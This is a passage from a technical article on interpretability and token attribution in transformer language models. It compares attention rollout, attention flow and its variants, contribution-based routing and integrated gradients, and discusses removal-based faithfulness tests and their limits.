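At layer 6, where the model makes its prediction, rollout and flow agree with ablation far better than raw attention does. The gap between their correlations, 0.71 and 0.70, is negligible because the correlations for individual sentences had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. Flow does better than rollout at layer 3 and in the comparison with gradients, and Abnar and Zuidema conclude that it is the more reliable of the two. They think flow's looser treatment of the weights helps because the graph simplifies the model so much that rollout's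 stricter arithmetic doesn't make the scores more accurate.

The first layer's raw attention deserves more notice than the paper gives it. Its correlation with ablation is 0.69, about the same as either method's at layer 6, and it does about as well as rollout in the comparison with gradients. So on this small model, averaging the first layer's heads and ignoring the later layers could give nearly the same ranking. That wouldn't be safe in general, because the first layer's weights don't reflect what later layers do with the information.

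The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 at layer 1 is odd too. At that layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the residual connection. Adding it raises the weight of CLS and halves the weights of all the other tokens, which keeps those tokens in the same order. If the raw weights were averaged over heads in the same way, the whole drop must come from CLS moving up the ranking. In a short sentence, one token can lower the correlation this much. If two rankings of ten tokens agree perfectly and we move the last token in one of them to the top, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.45. Some of the differences in the table may thus reflect how each method treats CLS rather than how well it ranks the words.

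Ablation and gradients are also attribution methods, with the weaknesses we've already seen. A correlation of 0.70 shows that attention flow largely agrees with ablation on this task, but it doesn't show which method is wrong when they disagree about a particular token.

Agreement was much weaker on a model that the researchers hadn't built for the purpose. They used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, further trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On 100 samples, all three rankings correlated only weakly with gradients at the last layer, with correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They didn't report ablation results for this model, so we can't tell whether attention flow or the gradients better reflected what the model used.

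### Checking individual sentences

A few worked cases offer more direct evidence because they show how changing a word affected the output. In one, the verb-number model got the verb's number wrong after "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands in for a plural noun. The subject of the missing verb is "female", but rollout and flow both gave a relatively high score to the plural noun. When Abnar and Zuidema made that noun singular, the model changed its answer, so the methods had found the token that misled the model, even though it was grammatically irrelevant.

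Metzger and colleagues report a case in which attention flow and ablation disagreed. A sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa gave "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji made positive the most likely label, at 0.59, so the emoji was critical in the ablation sense. Yet "killer" still had the highest flow score among the ordinary tokens. When they calculated the flow for each head separately, they found that averaging had hidden heads in which the flow to the emoji was 1.0.

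A separate graph for each head leaves out the other heads in the layers below, which also contribute to that head's input. Abnar and Zuidema therefore suggest using a single head in the layer of interest and combining all the heads in the layers below.

Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, used attention flow to investigate why their translation models sometimes left out a "not". This was the most common negation error in three of the four translation directions they checked by hand. One possible cause was that the negation didn't reach the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation. They computed the flow from the decoder's layers back to the source words and found nothing that would help to detect or fix the error. They concluded that the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of transferred information. I would put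 it more weakly, because a maximum flow is an upper limit on what the attention weights could carry. Even when "not" has a high score, the model could still have lost the information on the way.

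## What does attention flow leave out, and can it be used on generative models?

Attention flow assumes that attention weights measure how much information moves between positions. Researchers were already arguing about this when Abnar and Zuidema proposed the method. In 2019 Jain and Wallace claimed that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) summarizes their argument that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance and that different weights can lead to the same output. *LIG* also cites cases from Jain and Wallace's work in which randomizing the weights barely changed a model's accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that the weights still have some use.

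The poor correlation is weak evidence, because gradients and ablation also have flaws. The other point is stronger, and we can check it by counting. In BERT-base, a head's output at one position is a weighted average of vectors with 64 entries. A text of 100 tokens has 100 weights, but they only have to satisfy 65 equations to keep the output the same, one for each entry and one because the weights add up to 1. So there are at least 35 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the head's output or anything the model computes from it. Attention flow would generally give different scores after such a shift.

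### What the graph doesn't contain

An attention head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, which it computes from the vector at the attended position. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "key" a weight of 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.08 to the result, and "key" adds one of length 0.3. Attention flow would still give the first token eight times the capacity of "key", because it uses only the attention weights.

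A token can also matter by changing where a head attends. Heads compute each weight from the vectors at the attending and attended positions, so "to" might help a head put more weight on "key" than on "cabinets" without passing on any content. The graph contains only the resulting weights, so attention flow gives "to" no credit for this.

Attention flow also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which affect what the model does with information once attention has moved it. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OPT-125m, a small model that had to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. A feed-forward block in layer 10 raised the scores of numbers above 32. Attention can bring the "32" to the last position, but the comparison happens in the feed-forward block, which attention flow doesn't cover.

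Attention flow also doesn't use the target score, so it gives the same result for the targets "is" and "are". It can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it, because capacities are never negative.

### One function, two rankings

Attention flow also lacks implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. For example, in a one-layer network with two heads, a head whose value matrix is zero adds nothing to the output. Changing that head's attention weights doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the attributions that attention flow gives.

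| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working head, both networks | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Idle head, network A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Idle head, network B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Attention flow, network A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Attention flow, network B | 0.175 | 0.25 |

The flow scores are the averages of the two heads' attention weights, halved to account for the residual connection. The two networks always give the same output, but attention flow ranks token 1 first in one network and token 2 first in the other. Integrated gradients would give identical scores in both.

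Training rarely leaves a head with a value matrix of exactly zero, but Tufanov and colleagues point out that many known heads perform their function only in specific cases and are dormant otherwise. A dormant head's attention weights still add up to 1, so the head counts as much in the average as one that determined the prediction.

### Are the flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offered a theoretical reason to prefer attention flow. They proved that flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens, or other nodes, in a single layer. Their proof goes like this:

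1. Compute one maximum flow through the whole graph, and let $f_i$ be the amount that passes through token $i$.
2. Define the payoff $v(S)$ of a group of tokens $S$ as the amount of this flow that passes through the group.
3. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one doesn't change the flow through the others. Adding token $i$ to any group therefore raises the payoff by the same amount:

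$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_i$$

4. The Shapley value averages this increase over all orders of joining. Every term is $f_i$, so the average is $f_i$ too.

The payoff here is the total flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that it doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't when the model makes its prediction at a single position, because the total is then 1 for every input. The weights leaving each node add up to 1, so a flow of at most 1 can leave the output node, and the shares computed by attention rollout form a valid flow that reaches this maximum.

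They also suggest that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted everything the token contains about the label. But with softmax attention and a residual connection, every token that the output position can draw on has a flow above zero, and the payoff doesn't include the label.

Metzger and colleagues object to the third step. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in higher layers, even though no edge connects them. In their example, a node draws on two tokens with weight 0.5 each, and the next node draws on it with weight 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, but both together can send no more than that. Whichever token is added second contributes nothing, so a token's contribution does depend on which tokens are already included. The two tokens are interchangeable, yet a maximum flow algorithm may give one of them 0.5 and the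 other 0, which would violate the symmetry that Shapley values require.

The two-layer example from the preceding section has the same problem, since a joint flow may give token 1 anything from 0.2 to 0.9. To get a true Shapley value, we have to solve a new flow problem for each group:

| Tokens allowed | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.9 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Token 1 adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. Token 2 gets 0.45. These values are unique, and interchangeable tokens get equal values. But the number of groups doubles with each added token, so ten tokens require 1,023 flow calculations.

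Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values by definition. They call this correspondence trivial, and it is, because the same construction works for any list of scores. For example, if a group's payoff is the sum of its members' rollout scores, then rollout scores are also Shapley values.

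Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that rollout, raw attention weights and ablation scores can't be Shapley values outside degenerate cases. For raw attention, they assume that when a token is missing, its share of attention goes to the other tokens. For attention flow, they keep the original flow and leave out the missing token's part. So the difference between their results for the two methods comes partly from how they treat missing tokens. Their claim about ablation is false as stated, because when a payoff is the sum of each player's separate contribution, as it is in their own theorem about flows, removing one player lowers it by exactly that player's Shapley value.

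### Changing the capacities

*Generalized Attention Flow* addresses both the missing target score and the lack of a unique solution. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the graph but offer three choices of capacity, each averaged over the heads:

- the attention weight, as in the original method;
- the gradient of the target score with respect to the attention weight, with negative values set to zero;
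- the product of the weight and its gradient, again with negative values set to zero.

The gradient measures how much the target score would change if the head gave that position slightly more weight. By the chain rule, it is the dot product of the position's value vector and the gradient of the target score at the head's output, so it depends on the value vectors, the later feed-forward networks and the choice of target. In the idle head example, that head's gradient is zero, so both networks would get the same capacities. But the gradient is a slope at the real input, so it can miss a contribution where the output is saturated, and setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the prediction.

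Their penalty on nearly empty or nearly full edges, which makes the solution unique, is called a log barrier. For an edge with flow $f_e$ and capacity $u_e$, it is

$$-\mu\big(\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big)$$

where $\mu$ sets its strength. The penalty curves upward everywhere, so the combined problem has exactly one solution. In our two-layer example, a very weak penalty gives each token about 0.50.

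A unique solution has the benefit of giving two tokens the same score if swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that their scores are Shapley values, but they define the payoff as the sum of the tokens' flows, so this result is as trivial as the one by Metzger and colleagues. In our example, recomputing the flow for each group gave 0.55 and 0.45 instead.

They tested the scores on BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST2 and IMDB), other reviews (Yelp and Amazon) and news articles (AG News). They masked the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens, in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted label, where a larger drop indicates better scores.

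| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| Flow, weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Flow, product | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

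Attention flow did worse than integrated gradients on all five datasets with plain weights as capacity and better on all five with the product, although its lead was only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. On Yelp, two other methods beat it, and the better one scored 0.443. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typos in the reviews but don't test this explanation.

All three flow variants use the same framework, so the improvement comes from the gradients. The tests don't show whether the log barrier helps. The capacities contain no residual term, so the "weights" row is an imperfect test of Abnar and Zuidema's method.

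The choice of graph algorithm seems to matter less, except on one dataset. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) used the same three kinds of edge weight but replaced maximum flow with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. The product again did better than attention weights alone on every dataset. The paper leaves the earlier flow method out of its comparison, but both papers report the same figures for the methods they share, so we can compare their results. PageRank with the product was ahead on Yelp, Amazon and AG News by at most 0.008. Maximum flow was ahead by 0.015 on SST2 and by 0.118 on IMDB, which has the longest texts.

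### Why early tokens gain in generative models

All of these tests used encoders. In a generative model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first token is available to every position and the last token only to its own.

The effect is easy to see in a three-token example with uniform attention, where each position divides its attention equally among itself and any earlier positions. With the residual connection added as before, the first position draws only on itself, the second puts 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on itself, and the third puts 1/6 on each of the others and 2/3 on itself. The prediction comes from the third position.

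| Layers | Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Rollout | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 12 | Flow, one calculation per token | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Once a path reaches the first position, it can't leave, and each layer gives the remaining paths another chance to get there. After 12 layers, rollout assigns almost all the attention to the first token. Attention flow shows a weaker effect but ranks the tokens in the same order.

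Attention sinks, often the first token, make this worse. A common explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so when nothing in the text is useful to a head, it puts its weight on a position with a short value vector. This has little effect on the model's output but a large effect on the attention graph. Suppose the heads in a layer put an average of 0.8 of a token's attention on the first position. After we add the residual connection, the edge to the first position has a capacity of 0.4. The token's own residual connection takes 0.5, which leaves only 0.1 for the rest of its attention.

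Metzger and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed most to the total flow whatever the input was. They suggest that DialogPT may have learned this from Reddit's many very short comments, but that wouldn't explain the same result in GPT-2.

Their construction for generative models keeps only the edges that the model allows and ends at the last position before the predicted token. They also try to correct for position. Their requirement is that if every attention weight has the same value $c$, every token should get a score of $c$. To achieve this for a token at position $m$ and a prediction at position $n$, they divide the flow by

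$$1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$$

where $O$ is the number of tokens. But $m$ cancels out, which leaves $1 + O - n$. As printed, the formula divides all the scores for a prediction by the same number, so it can't change their order.

The correct divisor is $n - m$ for a graph with at least two layers. With equal capacities, $n - m$ separate paths connect the token to the output, and each can carry $c$. Dividing by $n - m$ would therefore satisfy their requirement, but real capacities aren't equal, because attention weights get smaller on average as the number of available positions grows. In the 12-layer example, this division turns the flow scores into 0.33, 0.42 and 0.67, so the last token now scores highest. We could instead divide each score by its value under uniform attention, which would make all three equal. Neither correction would remove an attention sink.

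For a similar reason, Azarkhalili and colleagues don't apply their PageRank method to generative models. They expect importance to accumulate at one end of the text, but in their account the late tokens gain it, because information moves from early positions to later ones. The software for *Generalized Attention Flow* also supports only encoders.

Attention flow may still be useful on a generative model if we compare the same token's score across predictions. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", Metzger and colleagues saw the flow shift strongly toward "profession" as the model predicted "doctor". The first token's advantage affects all the predictions, so it can't easily explain such a shift. We could similarly compare "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", where every token keeps its position.

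The problem is smaller for the input of an encoder–decoder model, because the encoder reads the whole input in both directions. Metzger and colleagues connect the encoder's final nodes to every layer of the decoder. They tried this on a model trained to find values that make a logical formula true. In the formula "$b$ or ($a$ and not $a$)", the part in brackets is always false, so only $b$ matters. The tokens for $a$ got much less flow than the token for $b$, even when the bracketed part came first. The test covers only one formula in two orders, but the right answer is known.

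### Replacing weights with contributions

Some methods still trace information through the layers but measure what each position adds. ALTI (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) uses the whole attention block, including the residual connection and the normalization step, to measure how much each token contributes to each position. It then combines these measurements across layers to score the input tokens. This avoids the mistake in the earlier example, where a large weight on a short vector looked important.

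Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, build on ALTI. The method starts at the prediction and works down through the layers. At each node it measures how much every incoming edge contributed, keeps the edges above a threshold, and continues from the nodes those edges come from. This leaves a small part of the full graph, containing the attention edges and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for the prediction. A head's contributions add up to its importance at that step, so a dormant head is assigned little importance even though its attention weights still add up to 1.

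Tufanov and colleagues built their tool on this method and tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters. They describe it as about 100 times faster than typical patching methods, in which researchers replace an internal vector with one from another run and measure the change in output. It finds the routes for all predictions in a text with a single forward pass, whereas patching needs a pass for each replacement.

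However, the scores have no sign, so a component that suppresses the predicted word looks the same as one that promotes it. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) raise this objection in *Every Component is a Lookup* and add that the method follows only the value vectors, so it misses tokens that steer attention. Their alternative, UNPACK, keeps the signs and also traces how earlier components influenced the attention weights.

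They tested UNPACK on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should continue with "Alice". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found heads that detect the repeated name and suppress it. UNPACK gave the correct name the highest score on 97% of 100 such prompts. This is a fairly easy test, because the answer appears in the prompt and the model can copy it. Stronger evidence is that the first "Bob" kept its credit while the second lost it, and that this pattern was absent when all the names were different. The pattern also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, after the first step back from the prediction, UNPACK's basic version still divides a head's credit among positions by attention weights alone.

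*LIG*, by Suzuki, Hino and Murata, uses integrated gradients to measure the contributions within a layer:

1. For each head, compute how much every incoming vector contributes to the head's output at one position.
2. Compute how much each head's output contributes to the vector that leaves the layer at that position.
3. Multiply the two contributions for each head and add up the products over the heads.
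4. Compare the result with integrated gradients computed across the whole layer at once.

The target score in each calculation is the distance between the output vector and its value at the baseline. The results therefore show which positions changed the vector most, but not which ones made "is" more likely relative to "are".

Suzuki, Hino and Murata ran this comparison on BERT-base with 1,700 sentences. They scaled the contributions to each position to add up to 1 and measured the distance between the two sets of scores. The lowest average distance was 0.214 when the baseline for the whole layer was the vector of the position being explained, and 0.769 when it was zero. They warn against comparing these absolute values, because the baseline also changes the scale. Still, the zero baseline probably causes a real mismatch, because the residual vector grows from zero in the whole-layer calculation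 but stays fixed in the second step of the two-part calculation.

Completeness holds at each step, so the products still add up to 1, but they may not divide the credit as a single calculation would. *LIG* also computes attributions only within each layer, so scoring input tokens would require combining its results across layers. Multiplying them, as rollout does, would be easier than computing a maximum flow, because integrated gradients can be negative and maximum flow requires nonnegative capacities.

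## How often do these methods find the tokens that matter?

Nobody can look up a token's true importance in a trained model, so researchers test attributions indirectly, usually by removing tokens and recording how the output changes. The goal is to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an attribution matches what drives the model's output.

### Deleting tokens and keeping tokens

If an attribution is faithful, deleting its highest-ranked tokens should change the output a lot. The size of this change is called comprehensiveness. Keeping only those tokens should change the output very little, and the size of that change is called sufficiency. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, delete one more token at each step and average the change over all $N$ steps:

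$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N\,s(x)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s(x) - s(x_{(i)})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the target score and $x_{(i)}$ is the input without its $i$ highest-ranked tokens. Sufficiency uses the same formula but deletes the lowest-ranked tokens first. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

Suppose two methods rank the tokens of "The key to the cabinets", and the target score is the probability of "is". Method A puts "key" first and "cabinets" second, and method B puts them the other way round. Both rank the remaining tokens "to", "the", "The". With made-up probabilities, starting from 0.60 for the full prompt, the test could go like this:

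| Tokens deleted | A, from the top | B, from the top | A, from the bottom | B, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For A, the drops from the top are 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50. Their sum is 2.32, and dividing it by $5 \times 0.60$ gives a comprehensiveness of 0.77. B's is 0.62. Sufficiency is 0.27 for A and 0.37 for B, so A scores better on both tests.

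Every ranking ends with all five tokens deleted, so the last row adds 0.17 to every score. Even a random ranking would therefore look fairly good, so we can't tell much from a score of 0.62 until we know what random rankings score.

The test is also a form of ablation, so it favours methods that treat missing tokens the same way the test does. Edin and colleagues replace deleted tokens with a space and also use a space as the baseline for the attributions. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the results might not hold for a different replacement.

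### Planting a cue and scrambling the model

Another approach is to create a case where we know which token matters. We add a rare token to many training texts with the same label, train the model, and confirm that inserting the token into new texts changes the prediction. A faithful attribution should then rank that token first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses this design. It avoids arguments about which tokens the model used, but finding a single decisive token is an easy test, and a method could pass it and still do badly when the evidence is spread over a paragraph.

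In a more basic test, parameter randomisation, we replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers, recompute the attribution, and compare the new token ranking with the original. If the two are nearly the same, we can't infer much from the heatmap about what the model learned.

Heatmaps from both families of methods could have features that remain when the model's parameters are randomised. A model with small random parameters has nearly uniform attention weights, and in the earlier 12-layer example with uniform attention, rollout gave the first token a score of 0.94. If a trained model's heatmap looks mostly the same, it reflects the architecture more than the training. With integrated gradients, randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings leaves each token's distance from the baseline unchanged, so tokens far from the baseline will still tend to get large scores.

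Failing this test is a strong reason to doubt a method, but passing is only weak evidence that it works, because a ranking can depend on the model's parameters and still be wrong. The recent comparisons below use removal tests and labels that mark the important words.

### Rollout against integrated gradients

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and several other models. Their own method (LTP) starts from the output direction of the target token and carries it back through the network in one pass. They used three datasets:

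- Known 1000, where the model completes a factual statement. They kept only statements that the model completed correctly.
- SQuAD v2.0, where the answer is one or two words in a supplied passage.
- IMDb, with 1,000 short film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

In these tests, deleting a token meant setting its embedding to zero. The first curve tracks the probability of the correct answer as more of the top-ranked tokens are deleted, and the second tracks it as more of them are kept. The total score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. "Averaged attention" in the table is the mean attention from the last position, without tracing through the layers.

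| Model | Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Rollout | Averaged attention | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known 1000 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| | SQuAD | 1.8 | 61.6 | 28.9 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| | IMDb | 1.5 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Known 1000 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 0.7 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| | SQuAD | 1.3 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| | IMDb | −1.2 | 15.9 | −27.8 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
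| Qwen3 4B | Known 1000 | 8.1 | 8.6 | −3.5 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| | SQuAD | 1.1 | 8.6 | 22.3 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Known 1000 | 9.8 | 9.1 | −8.3 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Known 1000 | 6.7 | 28.4 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| | SQuAD | 0.1 | 47.3 | 28.9 | 55.2 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients beat rollout in ten of the eleven comparisons, and rollout did worse than random in six, including all five on Known 1000. Averaged attention beat integrated gradients in ten comparisons and rollout in all eleven, so tracing the attention back through the layers made the ranking worse on these models. This is probably because rollout is biased toward early tokens.

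Information flow routes, which use contributions instead of attention weights, didn't do well either. On Llama 3.1 they scored below random on Known 1000 and IMDb.

Integrated gradients beat gradient times input in all eleven comparisons. This conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues, but they used a different version of gradient times input and other models and tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. Integrated gradients did badly on both Qwen models. One possible cause is an inaccurate integral, which could be tested by checking the sum of the scores.

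The type of task matters as much as the method. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1, deleting passage tokens at random left an area of 50.6 under the probability curve, while deleting them in order of their integrated gradients scores left 17.9. On IMDb, the figures were 84.4 and 81.3. Many words in a review carry the same opinion, so the model can still give the right label after several of them are deleted.

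These figures come from a single run, and Jantsch and colleagues were testing their own method. They say it consistently achieves the highest faithfulness, but averaged attention beat it on IMDb with Llama 2, and another method scored 20.5 on Known 1000 with Qwen3. Most recent comparisons have the same problem, because the people who propose a new method also choose the settings for the other methods, such as the baseline and number of steps for integrated gradients. The comparison between integrated gradients and rollout is a little more reliable, since the researchers had no stake in which of the two did better.

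### When the model repairs the damage

Removal tests rely on the output changing when an important token is taken away. Edin and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only if we remove both scores.

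The gradient misses the same thing. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $c_j$ the effect on the output logit $z$ per unit of that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k\Big)$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the weighted average over all positions. For the first token, the bracket is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the gradient is zero. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient is close to zero whenever all positions with substantial weight make similar contributions.

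To find out how common this is, they removed the two largest attention scores in a head, separately and then together. In Llama 3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. Earlier studies found sources of repair besides the attention mechanism: normalisation can rescale the remaining signals after an ablation, and some heads suppress a signal less once it gets weaker.

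The zero gradient applies only to influence through the attention scores. A token also contributes through its value vector, and gradient times input on the value vectors would give each of the first two tokens 0.5, while deleting one token at a time gives each a score of 0. If the baseline for integrated gradients replaces both tokens and the output drops from 1 to 0, completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. Attention flow doesn't perturb anything, so it uses the two weights of 0.5 as they are.

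GIM, the method that Edin and colleagues propose, changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly.
2. It treats the normalisation factors as constants.
3. It divides the gradient by 2 wherever the model multiplies two variables together.

For attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, with the same contributions as before, the gradient for the first token is 0.0017 at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, it is more than five times as large, because the third token's weight rises from 0.003 to about 0.04. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency to measure faithfulness. They report that GIM was more faithful than integrated gradients and the other gradient methods they tried.

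Self-repair affects those tests less than it affects single ablations, because the tests delete tokens cumulatively. When two tokens are redundant, the output drops only once both are deleted. This happens at the second step if a ranking puts both at the top, but only at the end if it puts one of them at the bottom.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests, which applies to any ablation, is that the model's output may change because the altered text is unlike anything in its training data, not because evidence was lost. Consistent with this, the result depends on what replaces the removed tokens.

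Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts, which they call retrieval infill. They then measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

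In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the original rise above 0.50. Filling the gaps with unrelated words, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", gives 0.61 and preserves only 39%. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate, which is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, falls from 92% with deletion to 68% with unrelated words.

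Switching from deletion to infill can reverse a ranking. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill, while the win rate for gradients stayed almost the same, at 83.7% and 83.4%. On long reviews the shift often went the other way. The same model's attention scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill.

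That gap was the most extreme. On short texts the median difference was 1.7 percentage points, and changing the replacement moved attention's score across the study's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The comparison with random tokens may be more useful. With deletion, 18 of 56 attributions did worse than random, and 14 of those 18 were based on gradients. A few were nearly tied with random, such as one at 49.6%, but others were far below 50%.

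For their main results, Basu and Chakraborty used plain gradients and attention averaged over all layers and heads, not integrated gradients, rollout or maximum flow. They left out integrated gradients for the larger models because of its memory use. They did test it on BERT, but their figures don't support their description of those results as strong. It significantly beat random tokens in 0% of examples on each of the five datasets, and on IMDb it had the lowest sufficiency score of the four methods (higher is better in this study).

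Researchers have proposed several remedies for the problem of unnatural inputs, and each changes the question a little.

- **Comparing with random tokens.** Random deletions break the text too, so beating them is better evidence than a large drop. In a test on written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty found that raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random steps gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of these, only the raw score was favourable.
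- **Using infill.** This keeps the length of the text, but the new words may carry evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty block words that indicate a label, and they admit that their list misses some.
- **Retraining.** F-Fidelity, a method from 2025, fine-tunes the model on damaged texts so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The test then describes the fine-tuned model, not the one we wanted to explain.
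- **Averaging over plausible tokens.** This avoids picking any single replacement.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach. To score a token, it takes the probability of the response given the full prompt, divides it by the response's average probability over everything that could fill the token's place, and takes the logarithm of the result. The average weights each candidate by how well it fits the surrounding text.

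Suppose only "key", "keys" and "door" could fit as the second word of "The key to the cabinets", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 respectively. The weighted average is $0.30 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.45$, so "key" gets a score of $\log(0.6/0.45) \approx 0.29$. A negative score would mean that the words that could fit there make the response more likely, on average, than the original word does.

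The full calculation tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 640,000 variants of a five-token prompt. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable candidates in future.

They compared their score with five other methods on six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The measures were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve, and infidelity, which is the squared error in using the attributions to predict the effect of random changes to the input. They report that their score was better than or close to the others in most cases, but they used only seven prompts, which is too few to rank methods. They also didn't test integrated gradients, rollout, or maximum flow. The tested method most similar to integrated gradients was gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at randomly chosen points between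 a baseline and the input.

### Toxic words and missing context

Researchers can test a method without damaging the texts by comparing its top-ranked tokens with a list of words that people consider important. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) made this comparison for three fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, on product reviews, hateful posts and fake news, using GPT-4.1 to rank the words that determined each label. The paper's method finds the main patterns in how a model's hidden vectors change from token to token, and scores each token by how strongly it contributes to them.

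On hateful posts, integrated gradients found 60% to 62% of the words on GPT-4.1's list and the new method found 64% or 65%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients pick out a narrow set of explicit toxic words and miss context that matters. They also masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the drop in the model's accuracy on these posts:

| Model | Integrated gradients | Principal components | DMDINTEL |
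|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 51.2% | 44.5% |

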